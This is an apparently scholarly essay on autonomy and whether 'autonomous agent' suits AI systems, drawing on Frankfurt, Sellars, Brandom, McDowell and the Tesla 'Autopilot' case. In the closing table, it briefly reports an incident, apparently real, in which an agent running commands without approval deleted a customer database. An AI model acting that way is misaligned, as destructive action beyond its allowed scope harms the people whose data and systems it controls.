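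Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer in a 1971 article on free will and the concept of a person. People have first-order desires, such as the desire for a cigarette, and second-order desires, which are desires about their first-order desires. The most important second-order desires are about which first-order desire to act on. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both crave and take the drug. The unwilling addict also desires to stay clean and wants to act on that desire, but he acts on his craving instead. The willing addict is content with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt thought that neither addict's will is free, because each would act on his craving whether or not he wanted to, but that the willing addict still takes the drug of his own free will.

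Critics soon asked what gives the second-order desire its authority. It is only another desire, and if it needs a third-order desire to endorse it, that one needs a fourth, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that someone can commit herself so decisively to a desire that further questions lose their point. A harder problem is where the higher-order desires come from. A cult may train its members to want to be obedient. Their desire to obey then agrees with their higher-order desires, but few people would call them autonomous.

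Other philosophers look at how a person responds to reasons. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. The process that produces the action must be moderately responsive to reasons and must be the person's own. A commuter who catches the same train every morning without thinking meets the first condition if news of a closed line would keep her at home. She meets the second if she understands how she comes to act as she does and accepts responsibility for it. Related accounts put more weight on the quality of a person's reasoning than on the answer she reaches. Incompatibilists add that certain causes would rule out self-determination however well she reasons.

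Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about responsibility, and Battaglia finds an account of autonomy implicit in it. But a person can be responsible without having much autonomy. A clerk whose boss bullies her into falsifying an invoice may deserve some blame, although she had little say in her working life. Relational theorists such as Marina Oshana, Catriona Mackenzie and Jennifer Nedelsky start from cases more like hers. They hold that autonomy requires recognition and respect from others, and access to meaningful choices. On the bolder version of this view, these relations are part of what autonomy is, so a person can reason impeccably and still lack it. This captures something about domination that the inward-looking theories miss. But officials could then cite a poor woman's lack of autonomy as a reason to disregard what she wants.

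### A thermostat, an addict, a conscript and a company

Once somebody has set the temperature, a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees unaided, provided the boiler works. This is the only task it can do, and it behaves predictably unless it breaks. It can't evaluate the setting, so it has no personal or moral autonomy.

An addict may raise money, find a dealer in a strange city and hide it all from his family. If a robot could do tasks that difficult, an engineer would rate its autonomy highly. But an unwilling addict lacks personal autonomy where the drug is concerned. Theories differ on the willing addict. He is autonomous if autonomy requires only that his desires be in harmony, but not if it requires responsiveness to reasons and no reason would ever stop him. Either addict may be honest in everything else because he thinks honesty is right. Philosophers call both single decisions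 and whole persons "autonomous", and for addicts it seems fairer to judge single decisions.

A conscript did not choose to join the army and does not decide when he gets up, but he may work alone all night on sentry duty, which gives him a degree of technical autonomy. Whether he has personal autonomy depends on the theory. If he wholeheartedly wants to serve, he passes Frankfurt's test, but a relational theorist will point out that he would have gone to prison for refusing. If an officer orders him to shoot prisoners and he refuses because he sees that it would be wrong, he exercises moral autonomy despite having hardly any freedom to arrange his own life. A rich man who does exactly as he likes and never considers anyone else has that freedom but does not exercise moral autonomy.

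A company can run for years without its shareholders' help, and its board can revise its aims. It is less clear whether those aims belong to the company or only to its directors. Suppose three directors agree to open a factory only if demand is high and the site is safe. The first thinks both conditions hold, the second accepts only the demand, and the third accepts only the safety. Each condition has a two-to-one majority, so a board that votes on the conditions separately will open the factory, although two directors think it should not. Christian List and Philip Pettit use such cases in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group can hold views that are not simply the sum of its members' views. If they are right, a company comes closer to personal autonomy than a thermostat does. Moral autonomy is harder to find in a company. It may adopt a code of conduct because its insurer demands one.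 When it adopts one because bribery is wrong, the directors are probably the ones who see that it is wrong.

### Whether machines gain what people lose

Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, argues that human and machine autonomy are different things, so more of one does not in itself mean less of the other. A system's autonomy is its operation without human control. A person's autonomy has two parts: authenticity, meaning that her beliefs and values are not the product of manipulation, and agency, meaning that she can make and carry out important choices. Prunkl is replying to writers who treat autonomy as though there were a fixed amount of it. Bayouth, Nourbakhsh and Thorpe wrote in 1997 of a "transfer" of human autonomy to machines, and Floridi and Cowls warned in 2019 that the growth of artificial autonomy may undermine human autonomy.

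Prunkl gives an example without a machine, in which Sarah is busy, asks her friend John to do her shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. She has delegated a task, but she has hardly given up her autonomy, since nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he bought. The case is less clear if she had no time and no alternative. Prunkl answers that everyone depends on other people and on things like electricity, and that the important question is whether a given dependence is morally defensible.

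The engineer who leaves her agent running overnight is in much the same position as Sarah, and she gains a free evening. The benefits claimant's position is different because she never agreed to anything. An automated decision can close off her options, as Prunkl says of loan applications. But a crude program that applies one fixed rule could stop her payment just as effectively as a sophisticated agent, so the system's degree of technical autonomy does not determine how much of her own autonomy she loses.

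Prunkl's conclusion holds best when "autonomous" means working unaided. But Prunkl lists the unpredictability of some AI systems among the real sources of risk to people's autonomy, and in Gottschalk-Mazouz's third group of definitions, unpredictability is one of the things "autonomous" means. A claimant who can't foresee whether next month's payment will arrive can't safely sign a lease. If the office replaces its fixed rule with a system that even its own staff can't predict, the new system is more autonomous in that sense, and the claimant has less control over her life.

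## The space of reasons: the difference between causes and reasons

The German study group on robotics placed personal autonomy in the "space of reasons". The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars introduced this phrase in section 36 of his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, where he was writing about knowledge rather than autonomy. He claimed that when we call a person's state knowledge, we are placing it in the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", not giving an empirical description of it.

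Someone might say of a woman at a bus stop that her pulse is 80, or that she knows the last bus has gone. A nurse can check the first claim with a watch. In making the second, the speaker credits the woman with being right and with being justified in her belief, so it makes sense to ask how she knows. If she only guessed, the speaker should withdraw the claim, even if the bus has gone.

Sellars came to this view by asking when a simple report such as "This is green" expresses knowledge. On what he calls the "thermometer view", it does so if the speaker reliably tends to make it in front of green things in good light. He thought this was half of the answer. Reliability, which a thermometer also has, gives the report authority, because other people can infer from the report that something green is there. But the speaker must also recognise that authority, which a thermometer does not do. She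 has to know that when she calls something green in good light, it generally is green.

It follows that a person cannot know even that a leaf is green without knowing many other things, such as what counts as good light. This seems to start a regress, since she must have learned that she is reliable from earlier observations, which would have required the same background knowledge. Sellars replied that those observations need not have been knowledge when she made them. A child may call leaves green for months before she understands what makes her a good judge of colour. Once she understands, she can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence.

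Sellars also held that following a rule takes more than behaving regularly. Thunder comes after lightning, but it is not following a rule. To follow a rule in his sense, a person must know or believe that the circumstances are the kind the rule applies to, and that knowledge or belief must help bring about what she does. By that standard, a thermostat set to 20 degrees conforms to a rule without following it.

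### The realm of law

The philosopher John McDowell developed the idea in his 1994 book *Mind and World* by contrasting the space of reasons with the "realm of law". Astronomers make sense of a planet's orbit by showing that it fits how things regularly happen, whereas we make sense of a woman's decision to walk home by showing that it was reasonable, given what she knew about the buses. McDowell's *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* (2018) extends the point from knowledge to thought in general, including mistaken thoughts and cases where something merely looks red to someone.

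McDowell also corrects his own earlier contrast, which had suggested that these are the only two ways of making sense of things. A biologist who explains what the heart's valves are for is neither deriving their movements from the laws of mechanics nor giving the heart's reasons. McDowell also finds Sellars's phrase "empirical description" unfortunate, because it is a fact that somebody knows something, and we can often discover that fact by observation. This leaves the claim that nobody can translate "she knows" without loss into words that leave out all assessment of whether she is entitled to her view.

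### What a speaker takes on

Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, treats the space of reasons as an abstraction from the human practice of giving and asking for reasons. A person who makes a claim changes what she owes to others and what they may do.

Suppose Nadia tells her brother Tom that it will rain this afternoon. She is now committed to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that the garden will get wet, and she can't consistently add that the afternoon will be dry. She has also entitled Tom to rely on what she said. He was about to paint the fence, but he knows, though she may not, that the paint needs six dry hours, so he puts the brushes away. If a neighbour asks why, Tom can answer that Nadia expects rain, and the neighbour can take any further questions to her.

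Nadia now owes the neighbour a reason if he doubts her. She says she read the forecast. He points out that forecasts are often wrong, and she adds that it is already raining in the next town. Each answer is another claim that he may challenge. If her reasons hold up, she is entitled to her commitment. But suppose the forecast was all she had, and it turns out to be yesterday's. She remains committed to the claim that it will rain until she takes it back, but she has lost her entitlement to it. Tom has lost his entitlement too, because he got it from her.

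Brandom describes the people in such an exchange as keeping score of who has claimed what and who was entitled to claim it, and their scores can differ. In one of his examples, a woman in a darkened room seems to see a candle ten feet away. An onlooker knows there is a mirror five feet away and no candle behind it. The onlooker can grant that she has good reason for her belief, but he won't say that she knows there is a candle there. To say that, he would have to treat her as committed to the claim and entitled to it, and also commit himself to it. Brandom concludes that knowledge is a social status, because it depends on the difference between crediting someone else with a commitment and undertaking one.

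Now suppose that the thermometer on Tom's wall shows 3 degrees. It is probably more reliable about the temperature than Nadia is about rain, and Tom relies on it without hesitation. But the thermometer has not undertaken any commitment. If the reading is wrong, he can recalibrate the thermometer or throw it away, but he can't ask it to withdraw a claim. According to Brandom, this is because a thermometer cannot tell what follows from its reading or what would be evidence for it. When Tom tells Nadia that it is 3 degrees outside, he is making the claim, and the thermometer's reliability is his reason.

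A parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red is not making a claim. Brandom thinks the same of a twenty-month-old who toddles into the living room and announces that the house is on fire. His seven-year-old sister could make a claim with the same words, because she knows that if the house were on fire, the family would have to get out, and that smoke in the kitchen would be evidence for what she said.

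Brandom and Sellars disagree about whether a speaker must be able to cite her own reliability. Brandom thinks that a person who reliably spots candles in dark rooms can be entitled to her reports even if she can't, as long as whoever credits her with knowledge can. McDowell defends Sellars's stricter view. He argues that an observer can support her report of a colour by saying that the light is good for telling colours, even though she didn't infer the colour from the light. An experienced nurse may often sense correctly that a patient is about to get worse but be unable to say how she can tell. For Brandom, colleagues who know her record may count her hunches as knowledge, while Sellars would require her to know that they are reliable. Even Brandom's more lenient view excludes the thermometer, because a speaker has to understand a claim before anyone can ask whether she is entitled to it.

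### From claims to actions

People ask for reasons for actions as well as claims. McDowell says that when we understand behaviour as intentional, we see it in the light of what the person wanted and believed. The neighbour who asks Tom why he has stopped painting wants that kind of answer, as did Anscombe's questioner at the pump.

The word "reason" also covers plain causes. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why we act from the reasons for which we act. The same sort of fact can be either kind of reason. If someone oversleeps and misses a lecture, oversleeping is a reason why they missed it, but not a consideration they acted on. If they keep oversleeping and go to see a doctor about it, it is a reason for which they go.

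Sandis says there are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, and we can find them in its programming and surroundings. It is a separate question whether the robot can also act on considerations that it takes to favour its actions. He thinks the answer matters if machines are to make important decisions for us.

*Can affordances be reasons?* distinguishes three kinds of reason. An explanatory reason explains why somebody does something, a motivating reason is one for which she does it, and a justifying reason is a reason for her to do it whether or not she acts on it. These can differ in a benefits office. Suppose a caseworker stops a woman's payment because she believes the woman has an undeclared job. The job is the caseworker's motivating reason. She believes in it because a clerk merged the files of two people with the same name, so the merger helps to explain why she stopped the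 payment. The woman has no job, so nothing justifies the decision. If another claimant's savings were over the legal limit, that would justify stopping the payment even if nobody had noticed.

If the office tells the first claimant that her file scored above a threshold, it has given her a true explanatory reason, but she can say very little in reply. If it tells her it believes she has a job, she can show that she doesn't.

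### What this implies about autonomy

If personal autonomy is a standing in this practice, then calling someone autonomous partly means that others may ask her for reasons and she may ask for theirs. A complete record of her movements would not amount to that standing, just as, for Sellars, a record of someone's reliable reports does not amount to knowledge. The standing is also social, since other people can hold her to her commitments.

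Independence is a poor measure of autonomy, understood as the ability to act for reasons. A judge relies on lawyers for the facts and on earlier cases for the law, and a higher court may reverse her decision. She works under more constraints than most people, but she has to justify her judgments and can do so. A sleepwalker who crosses town without help depends on no one, but has no reasons for the route.

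McDowell adds that a person who feels inclined to do something is free to step back, ask whether she should, and then do it or not. Even this may not be enough for autonomy. A ministry's press officer may answer every challenge to a policy that she had no part in choosing and privately dislikes. She gives reasons with ease, but the aims she defends are not her own. The ability to give and weigh reasons looks necessary for personal autonomy, but theories such as Frankfurt's are still needed to say what makes an aim a person's own.

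Brandom holds that there would be no commitments or entitlements if nobody treated anyone as having them, but his example of the toddler suggests that such treatment isn't enough. Parents who call the fire brigade do not turn the child's words into a claim he understands. Other people's attitudes sustain the practice as a whole, but they don't alone determine whether a given person has mastered it. This suggests an answer to the worry that officials could abolish a claimant's standing by never listening to her, or that a household could give its thermometer standing by talking to it. The claimant can complain that the officials refused to hear her reasons, but they have not taken those reasons away.

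### Reasons that are also causes

Donald Davidson criticized the contrast between reasons and causes, and did more than anyone to overturn the consensus behind it. When he published an article on the subject in 1963, many of his contemporaries believed that a reason for action could not be a cause of anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they even denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling.

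According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, his argument starts from the fact that we often have many reasons for doing something but do it for only one of them. Suppose a man who visits his sick aunt is fond of her and also hopes to inherit her house. Either would be a reason to go, and he is aware of both. If he went for the sake of the house, something must make that true. Davidson's answer is that this reason caused him to go and the other did not.

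If Davidson is right, nobody can define the space of reasons as the place where causes stop, but its defenders don't need that definition. Davidson denied that any strict laws connect mental events with physical ones or with one another, so on his view reasons can be causes without explaining actions the way physics explains orbits. In a colloquium published as *Reason and Nature* (Willaschek 2000), McDowell makes the related point that an event conforms to a law only under some description. A physiologist could describe the visit to the aunt as a series of muscle contractions, and a cousin could describe it as an attempt to get the house. Only the cousin's description makes sense of the visit by giving a reason for it. The useful contrast is therefore between what is merely caused and what somebody can also justify or criticise. Finding the cause of an output, whether in a brain or in a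 program, does not show that there was no reason for it.

McDowell acknowledges that this reply leaves a difficulty about freedom. If every action has some description under which it falls under natural laws, it is unclear how describing it differently could make it free. He considers denying that such laws cover everything that happens. But then, he says, we would have to explain how free actions relate to the machinery underlying thought and action, which very plausibly does fall under them.

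### Infants and animals

The account also seems to exclude too many creatures. A baby reaching for its mother and a deer running from a wolf both appear to have some grasp of what they are doing. Brandom accepts the exclusion. In his view, animals without language have no beliefs or knowledge in his sense, only states that resemble them, and they share with a human observer only a reliable tendency to respond differently to different things. The parrot has this tendency too, and describing the deer this way seems to leave out its apparent grasp of what it is doing.

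McDowell's better reply is that the deer runs from something that really is a reason to run, but can't respond to the danger *as* a reason. We can literally credit the deer with awareness, purposes and even knowledge. But to respond to the danger as a reason, it would have to step back from its inclination to run and ask whether the danger justified running. McDowell thinks only language makes this possible, because a creature that can say how things are can consider a fact without simply being moved by it. He reserves the space of reasons in the strict sense for language users, but insists that the lives of other animals contain its forerunners.

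He gives rather little argument that language is the only way to gain this distance. A chimpanzee that puts down one stick and picks up a longer one at least looks as though it might be weighing something. If some animals can step back without words, they belong in the space of reasons too, but what belonging consists in stays the same. Excluding a creature from that space also doesn't settle how we may treat it. The pain a kick causes a dog is reason enough not to kick it, even though the dog can't demand a justification.

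Unlike deer, infants normally grow into the practice. McDowell calls the result a second nature, a way of being acquired through upbringing, and regards it as no more mysterious than puberty. The change is presumably gradual. Parents ask a three-year-old why she hit her brother long before she can give a decent answer, and being asked helps her learn to give one.

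## The argument that the term "autonomous agent" assumes too much

An engineer who calls a program an autonomous agent usually means that it does its work without help, not that it has learned to give reasons, as a three-year-old does. Several philosophers still object to the term because they think it applies ideas about persons to machines without any argument. They often criticize an "instrumentalist" account of autonomy. The label causes some confusion because philosophers use it for at least three views, and some of the objectors hold one of them.

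### Three views that share a name

On the *means-end reading*, a system is autonomous if it picks suitable means to ends that someone has given it. Engineers often define autonomy this way. Gransche's *Normgiving Technology?* quotes three engineers who wrote in 2012 that an autonomous system can select among several sequences of actions "in order to achieve its goals". In 2008, the US standards institute NIST published a working group's more careful definition, which specified that human operators or another system assign those goals.

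The *predictive reading* comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will do what its maker built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and expects it to act accordingly.

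Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate the states of its circuits, and probably couldn't follow its program, but she can predict that it will try to save its queen. Dennett held that anything we can predict and explain in this way is "an intentional system, whatever its innards". He thought that the patterns this "intentional stance" picks out are real, and that people have beliefs in no deeper sense than this. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, calls the view instrumentalist because it does not require inner mental representations. On the standard account, by contrast, someone takes coffee from the cupboard because she wants coffee and believes it is there, and nothing she does without such inner states is an action.

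A system can fit the means-end reading without fitting the predictive one, or the reverse. A thermostat can only switch on or off, which hardly counts as picking means, yet we can predict its behavior well enough by saying it wants the room at 20 degrees. AlphaGo picked its means superbly, but professional players who thought of it as wanting to win still failed to predict the moves they took for mistakes.

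The *tool view* holds that machines, however complex, are means by which people act. The philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson defends a version of it. According to Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, she thinks that people set the targets and machines carry out the functions, so a computer system can be a moral entity but never a moral agent. Tollon calls this an "instrumentalist view of technology". Dennett's instrumentalism leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, since many AI systems would count as agents under it.

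In 2014, Johnson and Merel Noorman accepted that a machine can be an agent by making a real causal difference alongside people, or by acting on someone's behalf, as trading software does for an investor. Tollon finds both uses harmless. He and Johnson are wary only of adding "autonomous" to "agent".

### The argument step by step

The critics are attacking the means-end and predictive readings. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

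1. "Autonomous" and "agent" get their meaning from persons, who set their own ends and answer for what they do.
2. Instrumentalist definitions keep the outward performance of such persons and drop the justification.
3. People who apply the term to machines still draw conclusions that fit only the richer meaning. They conclude that the machine has ends of its own, that it has a self, or that it can be to blame.
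4. So the term brings in claims about machines that nobody has defended.

Decker and Gutmann devoted the last part of their 2012 volume to the closely related question of how valid it is to describe robots "in the role of human actors."

The argument depends on premise 3. If people kept the technical and personal meanings of "autonomous" apart as easily as they do the two meanings of "virus", the conclusion would not follow even if premises 1 and 2 were true.

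### Where the words come from

Gransche agrees with much of premise 1. He follows Kant in holding that an autonomous person both makes a law and is subject to it. She can judge that a rule is valid and applies to her, and still decide to make an exception for herself. He thinks no robot could do that. A car that was autonomous in this full sense could refuse to drive to Munich because it wanted a day off.

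He nevertheless refuses to say that engineers use the word wrongly. If someone insists that one use is correct, someone else can object by appealing to an older one, such as the political autonomy of the Greek city-states. Applying the word to persons was itself an extension of that older use, and also a little odd, since a person has no population of inner citizens to make laws for.

"Agent" fits premise 1 even less well. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) suggests that AI researchers probably borrowed the word from fields such as physics and biology, where an agent is anything that produces an effect. The earliest AI publication Bent found that uses the word, a 1973 paper on a model of computation, describes "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script", so the agent it describes does not set its own ends.

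Premise 1 is therefore mostly wrong as history. A weaker version survives, which is that persons are now the standard case of autonomy for most people who hear the word. Gransche explains the effect with Paul Ricœur's theory of metaphor. If a poet writes that nature is a temple, the reader understands that it is not literally one but is like one in some respects. "Autonomous robot" works similarly, but few people notice the metaphor. They have to work out for themselves which properties of persons apply to the robot (nobody is steering it) and which do not (free will, for instance). Whether they manage this is a question about hearers, so the weaker premise needs the same kind of evidence as premise 3.

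Critics also have to say what the richer meaning is, and some rely on undefended claims to do so. Tollon complains that Johnson bases moral autonomy on a kind of human freedom that rules out determination by earlier causes. Many philosophers deny that such freedom exists or that responsibility requires it. If the critique depended on it, we would have to settle whether people have free will before we could tell whether "autonomous" suits a machine. Tollon calls this "metaphysical baggage". A critic can avoid it by describing the autonomy of persons in terms of answerability, since others can properly demand a justification from someone even if that person's reasons are also causes.

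The parts of the richer meaning may also be separable. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) distinguishes basic, autonomous and moral agency. It holds that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy because they work within pre-programmed objectives. But given this distinction, a machine could in principle have basic agency without the other two kinds. Premise 1 treats setting ends and answering for one's conduct as inseparable, and a defender of artificial agents can fairly ask why.

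### Whether the definitions leave out justification

A traffic light and a police officer can direct the same cars through the same junction. Johnson and her co-authors use this example to argue that performing the same task does not make two things morally alike. A driver can ask the officer, but not the light, why the lorries went first, and the officer's answer may be good or bad.

The means-end definitions don't mention justifications or the people who can give them. Popa gives the example of a program that monitors users' mental health and can recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance. When the information is ambiguous, it overestimates the risk that a user will harm herself. Its workings explain how it reached a particular estimate, but not why erring in that direction is sensible. The designers can explain that they made it err this way because they wanted people in distress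 to seek help. The program may set itself smaller goals along the way, but these serve the goal its designers chose.

Engineers sometimes reply that an autonomous system, unlike an automatic one, can *decide*. Gransche thinks this explains one unclear word with another. When a person decides, she has already judged which possibilities count as options. Someone running late for a train could sit down or hold her breath, but she doesn't consider these because they wouldn't get her to the station. He argues that a machine, by contrast, compares given options by given criteria. The claim that the options are given looks dated now that a coding agent can propose repairs its user never imagined. It is still fair to ask where the criteria came from, even if the system learned them in training, because people chose the training.

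Premise 2 is less accurate about Dennett. The intentional stance works only because its user treats the system as rational, and so has to ask what it would make sense for the system to do. "It moved the rook because the queen was under threat" explains the move by giving a reason. The stance does omit the obligations that Brandom describes. On his account, a person who makes a claim owes others a defence of it or a retraction, but a chess player can predict the computer's next ten moves without supposing that it has any obligation to her.

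Some thin definitions of agency even include norms. Popa defends a notion of "minimal agency" that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, which requires a system to be distinct from its surroundings and to act there by itself according to some goal or norm. She then asks who sets that goal or norm. Biologists can explain an animal's goals by survival and reproduction even if the animal can't represent them, whereas an AI system's goals come from problems that people want to solve. Even artificial organisms that could reproduce would, in her view, do so because it suited the research project, perhaps because breeding them was cheaper than building each generation. She concludes that AI systems can have a kind of agency but not moral agency. Her position is more moderate than the critics', and it suggests that the critics should worry less about missing norms than about who sets them.

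Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders reply more boldly that their definition does omit most of what philosophers associate with persons, but that this is not a fault. In a 2004 paper they argued that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which one describes it. A level of abstraction is a chosen set of things to observe, each with a defined range of possible values. A buyer might describe a used car by its price, age and mileage, while a mechanic might describe it by its oil pressure and brake pad thickness, and both descriptions can be correct.

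Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent, at a fairly high level of abstraction, if it meets three conditions. It must be *interactive*, so that it and its environment affect each other. It must be *autonomous*, so that it can change its state without a direct outside cause. It must also be *adaptable*, meaning it learns from its interactions. People and some programs meet these conditions, which do not include having goals. Floridi and Sanders answered the objection that an agent needs goals by saying that goal-oriented behaviour was enough. Gransche rejects this answer because a system can orient itself towards goals that somebody else has set.

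Popa reports two other objections. Johnson argued in 2006 that a description of artificial systems misses something central if it ignores that people design them and use them in a social setting. Grodzinsky and colleagues added in 2008 that a designer's intentions still constrain a system even at levels of abstraction where nobody can see them. Popa thinks these objections show that the description is incomplete, not false.

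That seems right, but it leaves room for a mistake. Suppose a benefits office describes its work only by the files that come in and the decisions that go out. At this level, a caseworker and a program that stop the same payments are the same kind of thing. If the office also observes what happens when a claimant disputes the reason for a decision, the two may look very different, because the caseworker can defend her reason or give it up. Floridi and Sanders can say that the narrower description was correct for its purpose. The mistake would be to use that description to establish that the program is an agent, and then to treat the program as something that can answer complaints.

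Another defence is that nothing is autonomous by itself. Bächle, in *The age of machine autonomy?*, distinguishes self-sufficiency (the ability to take care of oneself) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control). Nobody has either completely. People depend on language, laws and their bodies, much as a robot depends on its charger and its programming. Bächle therefore treats autonomy as a feature of the relations between people and machines, and cites Bradshaw and colleagues, who call "autonomous systems" a "misnomer". On a view like this, how far machines can be autonomous depends on the setting and on what people want the concept for. If people and machines come to count as equally autonomous, it will be because people chose to use the word that way, not because machines became more intelligent.

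The two cases still differ, because a person also depends on other people to ask for her reasons and listen to them, which a charger doesn't do for a robot.

In a later paper, *Artificial Systems*, Tollon argues that people ascribe agency rather than discover it, and that they do so because they want to know whether something is responsible for its actions. This helps the critics, because if ascribing agency is a way of taking a position on responsibility, then a vendor who calls a payment program an agent has taken one and should defend it. Most vendors would presumably answer that they were only describing what the product does.

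### What people infer from the label

Premise 3 is a claim about what people do with a word, so examples and experiments matter more than definitions. Critics can cite Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, who wrote in 2002 that an automatic system does exactly what its programmers specified, whereas "an autonomous system has free will". Gransche, who quotes him, thinks Clough was either using "free will" as a metaphor for selecting options or describing human autonomy by accident. Critics can also cite Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who writes about military robots, who stated in 2007 that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand".

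Tollon answers Sparrow with the example of a drone that flies itself to a location a person has programmed. The strike kills civilians because the person chose the wrong location. The drone was autonomous in the engineering sense, but nobody would hold it responsible. The example counts against both Sparrow's sentence and premise 3, because readers apparently have no trouble calling the drone autonomous without blaming it. Tollon also notes that Sparrow took no position on whether machines could be fully autonomous. Sparrow may have intended the richer meaning throughout, in which case he did not switch meanings.

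Later academic writing offers evidence both for and against this argument. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents published since 2023. It quotes one passage in which the word "agent" links blame with autonomy. The passage's author reasons that questions about AI's responsibility presuppose that AI can do blameworthy things, that systems which can do so are intelligent systems, "otherwise known as agents", and that agents have or could have autonomy. But the review also quotes Mussgnug, who explicitly uses the vocabulary of agents as a technical term and disclaims any notion of moral agency, so writers can evidently keep the meanings separate when they try.

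Experimental evidence suggests that labels matter to the general public. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants. In one, the researchers told participants nothing about a decision-making system except the term for it, which they varied among ten, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". Participants rated properties such as how complex, controllable and humanlike the system was, and judged whether it or a person would do better at tasks such as medical diagnosis. In the other experiment, participants read short scenarios in which a system assigned work, scheduled shifts, hired people or evaluated them. The scenarios came from an earlier study by Lee, who had found that people considered an "algorithm" less fair than a human manager at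 hiring and evaluation, but saw little difference at assigning and scheduling. Langer and colleagues replaced the word "algorithm" with other terms to see whether the ratings would change.

The term affected both how participants perceived the system, such as how complex they thought it was, and how they evaluated it, such as how much they trusted it. This is good evidence that a name alone can change people's expectations. It is only indirect evidence for premise 3, because neither "autonomous" nor "agent" was among the ten terms, and trusting a system is different from believing that it has ends or deserves blame. Researchers could easily design a direct test. They could describe the same program making the same serious mistake, call it an "autonomous agent" for half the participants and an "automated program" for the rest, and ask both groups whose fault it was.

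California's case against Tesla concerns names much closer to "autonomous". From May 2021, the company advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although a person had to supervise the car. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought accusations in November 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla's lawyers argued at a June 2024 hearing that the company had told drivers in numerous disclosures to supervise the car, and that "capability" referred to what the car would do after future software updates. The judge let the case go ahead.

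In November 2025, an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla, reasoning that a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with Full Self-Driving Capability can travel safely without the driver's constant attention. The judge called this belief wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter", according to the Daily Dot's *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags “autopilot” as misleading*. The California DMV adopted the findings in December (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025), but reduced the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence.

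Tesla complied and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026) reports that the company also asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, which it called "deeply flawed". In its complaint, dated 13 February 2026, Tesla argued that regulators had never proved that consumers were misled into thinking the cars needed no supervision, according to the electric-car site EVMagz. In a separate federal case, a court of appeals decertified the classes of buyers suing over self-driving claims because there was no evidence that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

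Tesla's objection has some force as a point about evidence, because a judge can apply the legal standard of what a reasonable consumer would believe without surveying anyone. More importantly for premise 3, the mistaken belief in this case was about technical autonomy. The DMV complained that buyers might think the car could drive unsupervised, not that they might think it chose its own destinations or deserved the blame for a crash. This is different from the mistake the philosophers describe, though it may put a driver in more danger.

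People who fear autonomous machines often imagine something free of every constraint, including moral ones, which doesn't match philosophers' richer meaning of "autonomous". For Kant, an autonomous being binds itself to moral principles, so a machine that was autonomous in this sense would be rather reassuring.

Gransche worries more about influence in the other direction. If people and robots are both called "autonomous", he argues, people may come to understand their own autonomy as rule-following and optimisation, and forget aspects such as empathy or the freedom to reject a goal. Battaglia also examines how the concept of personal autonomy changes when people extend it to AI, particularly in defence. A manager might, for example, praise a caseworker's autonomy because she clears her files without asking for help, but never consider whether she may refuse an instruction she thinks is wrong.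 Gransche bases his prediction on a theory of metaphor, not on data, and it would be hard to separate the word's effect from everything else that happens in an office.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than step 4. Labels affect how much people expect of a machine, and some writers have moved from "autonomous" to claims about free will or blame with little argument. The evidence doesn't show that everyone who uses the term is committed to such claims. Those who do make them need an argument beyond the fact that a system satisfies a technical definition.

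### Whether to change the word

Proposals for a better vocabulary differ in what they would prevent. One way to compare them is to rewrite a sentence about an accident like the one at PocketOS using each proposal's terms.

| Proposal | How the sentence would read | What a reader might still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No change | An autonomous agent deleted the customer database. | She might think that it had aims of its own. |
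| "Automated" | An automated system deleted the customer database. | She might picture a scheduled job that follows fixed steps. |
| "Agentic" | A highly agentic system deleted the customer database. | She might not hear any difference from "agent". |
| Stated respect and condition | A program that could run commands without approval deleted the customer database after its credentials failed to match. | She might miss the point, because the sentence is long. |

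Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, wants people to call driving and other systems "automated" instead of "autonomous", because people set the goals and rules from outside. Rehak also thinks calling AI systems agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that use them. "Automated" has the advantage of prompting people to ask who automated the task.

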